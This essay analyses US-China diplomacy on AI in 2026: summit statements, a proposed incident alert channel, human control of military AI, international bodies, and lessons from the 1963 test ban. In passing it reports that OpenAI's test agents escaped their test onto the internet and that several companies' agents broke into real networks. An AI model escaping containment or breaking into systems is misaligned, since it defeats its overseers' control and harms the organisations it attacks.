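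After the May summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed deals covering 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but not AI. China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

In September the American and Chinese governments published almost the same three sentences on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces will conclude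 a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could do as much as the AI talks to prevent an accidental war.

The boldest claim came after the Shenzhen summit, and only from the American side. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

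These are very different rules. Suppose a commander approves an attack at 6 a.m., and 500 drones then choose their own targets until noon. The attack satisfies the narrow rule because a human launched it, but each drone's choice of target breaks the broad one. The two governments have published no joint text containing either rule. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for human control of AI but does not mention weapons in that connection. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

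### An alert channel without a threshold

The incident channel could become the most useful of these agreements, but the governments have published few details about it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither country had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

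They have not defined a serious incident either. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test in July, the known victims were American companies. Washington would have had nothing to report if the channel covers only attacks on the other country. If it also covers systems that might reach the other country, Washington should have called Beijing as soon as it learned that the agents had escaped onto the internet.

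A crisis call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China refused.

Governments may have good reasons to stay silent. Suppose American officials told Beijing exactly which cryptography had the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Chinese banks could protect themselves sooner, but Chinese spies would learn which American messages they might be able to read.

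It may also matter which officials run the talks. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that this September the two sides held an AI dialogue within their trade negotiations. Trade officials meet often, which could keep the talks going. But AI safety might suffer whenever the two countries fall out over tariffs, and they have yet to settle the future of their tariff truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

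*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the United States and China to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. This would be a modest step, because each country would still decide for itself which models to allow. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions neither the tests nor the channel.

### What other international bodies can compel

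In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are restricted to non-military uses of AI. The panel is meant to produce an annual summary of research that informs policy without prescribing any. It cannot make a company hand over data, and the dialogue cannot pass rules. The United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

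The international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government bodies that study and test AI in countries such as the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. They compare methods and run joint tests. The network cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release, and many of its members rely on companies to grant them access voluntarily. The institutes are also small. Britain gave its institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a leading private lab spends in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British think tank Chatham House.

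Governments have gone a little further on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks require consensus, so either country can block the result.

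In an August letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, called on governments to work together on safeguards for the release of advanced AI models, but the board has no power to delay or block a release itself.

### American objections

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He worries about slowing innovation and losing the American lead. In May he told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to set "when we are competing with each other", as quoted by Geopolitechs.

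A rule that binds both the United States and China might ease the worry about losing the lead, but only if it preserves that lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. A ceiling on model capability would stop them at once, and Chinese developers would catch up nine months later. If both countries instead had to wait 60 days between finishing a model and using it to build the next, the Americans would stay ahead. A government that wants to keep its lead should therefore find shared waiting periods easier to accept than a shared ceiling, although China has the opposite interest.

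Sovereignty is a more basic objection. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Better inspections would not change his mind, because he objects to international bodies having control at all. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Washington can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to share that power with other countries. An alert channel or an exchange of testing methods avoids this objection.

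The United States wants China's help in keeping advanced models away from criminals and terrorists, which could lead to a stronger agreement. Bessent said in May that the two countries would discuss how to stop such "non-state actors" from getting the models. China has the same interest, since its own banks and power stations are vulnerable.

But Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which wins them users around the world. China would have to restrict some of these releases, and American companies would have to protect their closed models better against theft. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training, which suggests a compromise where companies could keep publishing their models if they first reduced the most dangerous abilities.

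### What China wants, and why it is suspicious

China says the UN should play the central role in governing AI and that rules should rest on "broad consensus" instead of the wishes of a few countries. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

Chinese scholars doubt that Washington wants cooperation for its own sake. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian writes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates American policy debates, and that export controls and investment limits increasingly serve national security. Xiao warns that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if each country treats every advance by the other as a loss.

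If the US proposed a limit on computing power, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect another attempt to keep their country behind. Three days before Trump and Xi met at the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

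American officials also have reasons to be suspicious. Until someone defines human control of AI, China can call for it without giving anything up. Supporting a slow UN process does not delay any Chinese company, and it appeals to the many countries that resent American dominance. Wilkinson and colleagues also think China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' parameters and training. Monitoring devices that reveal only whether a company broke the rules might avoid this problem, but they do not exist yet.

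The United States could also sell China better chips in exchange for inspections, with the chips going to data centres that both countries could monitor. This bargain may become less attractive to China with time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China is building its own supply. He thinks Chinese companies are many years behind, so chips better than the H200 might still tempt them. But selling such chips would reverse current American policy.

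### Countries without frontier developers

Many other governments care more about getting AI than about restraining it. Wilkinson and colleagues find that poorer countries often prioritise access to computers, data and models. Countries such as Britain are relying on AI for economic growth, which makes them reluctant to regulate it strictly. Wilkinson and colleagues also report that the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries, has not yet appeared in AI. Many governments that might have copied the EU have chosen lighter rules or closer relations with Washington or Beijing.

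These countries still have a lot to lose from a hasty release, and the new alert channel does not include them. If a faulty American model began breaking into banks worldwide, the Chinese government might get a call within the hour, while the Kenyan government would find out from the news. Kenya would gain from receiving the same alerts, and from early access to models that help defenders repair software. In return, it might agree to report incidents and refuse to host unlicensed training. It would have little reason to join an agreement that offered only restrictions.

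### Would a crisis bring agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules are close to impossible now, but that a crisis could briefly make them possible. They do not want a crisis, but they advise preparing for one because frightened governments mostly use the plans and institutions they already have.

Their best example of cooperation is the response to the 2008 financial crisis. All the large economies were losing money at once, officials broadly understood how the crisis was spreading, and central banks already had emergency powers. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. The Covid pandemic killed millions of people but led to far less cooperation. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

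The paper therefore recommends writing treaty texts in advance, with parts that governments can add or remove to suit the emergency. American officials and others, for instance, prepared a draft of the 2016 treaty amendment on gases used in refrigerators years before enough countries supported it. Safety institutes would get formal duties in an emergency, and governments would agree beforehand on what triggers those duties. Some of this needs no treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to cover market shocks caused by AI.

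### The test ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis is a harder test of this argument than the financial crisis, because it involved two rivals who each suspected the other of cheating. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. At one point the Americans needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water.

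The treaty's history supports the advice to prepare. Diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft partial ban two months before the crisis. When the three governments met in Moscow in July 1963, they finished the text in under two weeks.

But the crisis did not make the rivals accept inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviets offered no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect most of the banned tests from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both then carried out more tests underground than they ever had above ground, and kept developing their arsenals. The treaty did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public.

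An AI crisis might similarly produce rules that each country can check for itself. The United States and China can each see whether the other's companies have published a dangerous open-weight model or put one on sale, but not what those companies do in-house. If a crisis frightened them, the two governments might therefore agree on rules for public releases within weeks without restricting secret training or military AI.

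Rival governments would also have to agree on what had happened. In 1962 both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba. If AI agents shut down a power grid, one government might blame an attack and the other an accident, and Xiao worries in her essay that officials will struggle to tell which it was. Such a crisis would look more like Covid than like the financial crash, and it could start a war before governments took up a treaty drafted in advance.

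The events of summer 2026 are only weak evidence for the crisis theory. Trump and Xi announced the alert channel in September, after test agents from several companies had broken into real networks. But China had announced the AI dialogue in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, and Bessent was already talking about a shared protocol. He mentioned the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos, so a powerful new model may have done as much as any accident to bring the two sides together.

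### Starting with two or three governments

The test ban also shows that a few governments can start without the rest. Three governments wrote it, and more than 100 countries signed within months. China and France refused to sign. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud by countries that already had the bomb, and tested its own the next year. The Chinese government now says that a small group should not write the rules for AI, so it would be awkward for Beijing to write them with Washington alone. Sun says that cooperation between the two is not meant to create a "G2" that runs the world.

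A large group without the main rivals has a different weakness, which is that members may leave when a rival outside the group threatens them. When talks on landmines stalled in Geneva in the 1990s, willing governments negotiated their own ban, which more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five of its neighbours decided to leave the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia still had. If the Geneva drafting on autonomous weapons fails, willing governments could write a similar treaty, but it would face the same problem.

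An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers. But the two countries could not enforce a limit on training by themselves, because advanced chips depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and data centres in many other countries could host a banned project. If the other countries' governments had no say in the rules, some might see little reason to report their chips or turn away a profitable customer.

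The excluded countries may also bear costs that nobody considered. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered from the 2008 crisis but had little influence over the new financial rules, many of which they then had to accept. An AI agreement between the United States and China could easily protect those two countries' banks but not Kenya's.

Washington and Beijing could reduce this problem without waiting for 190 governments to agree. They could pass alerts on to everyone affected, publish the terms for joining, and give new members a vote on later changes. Washington would find the vote hardest to accept, because it objects to foreign control. Alerts might be easier to start with, because they help the countries that receive them immediately and don't require the sender to give up any power.
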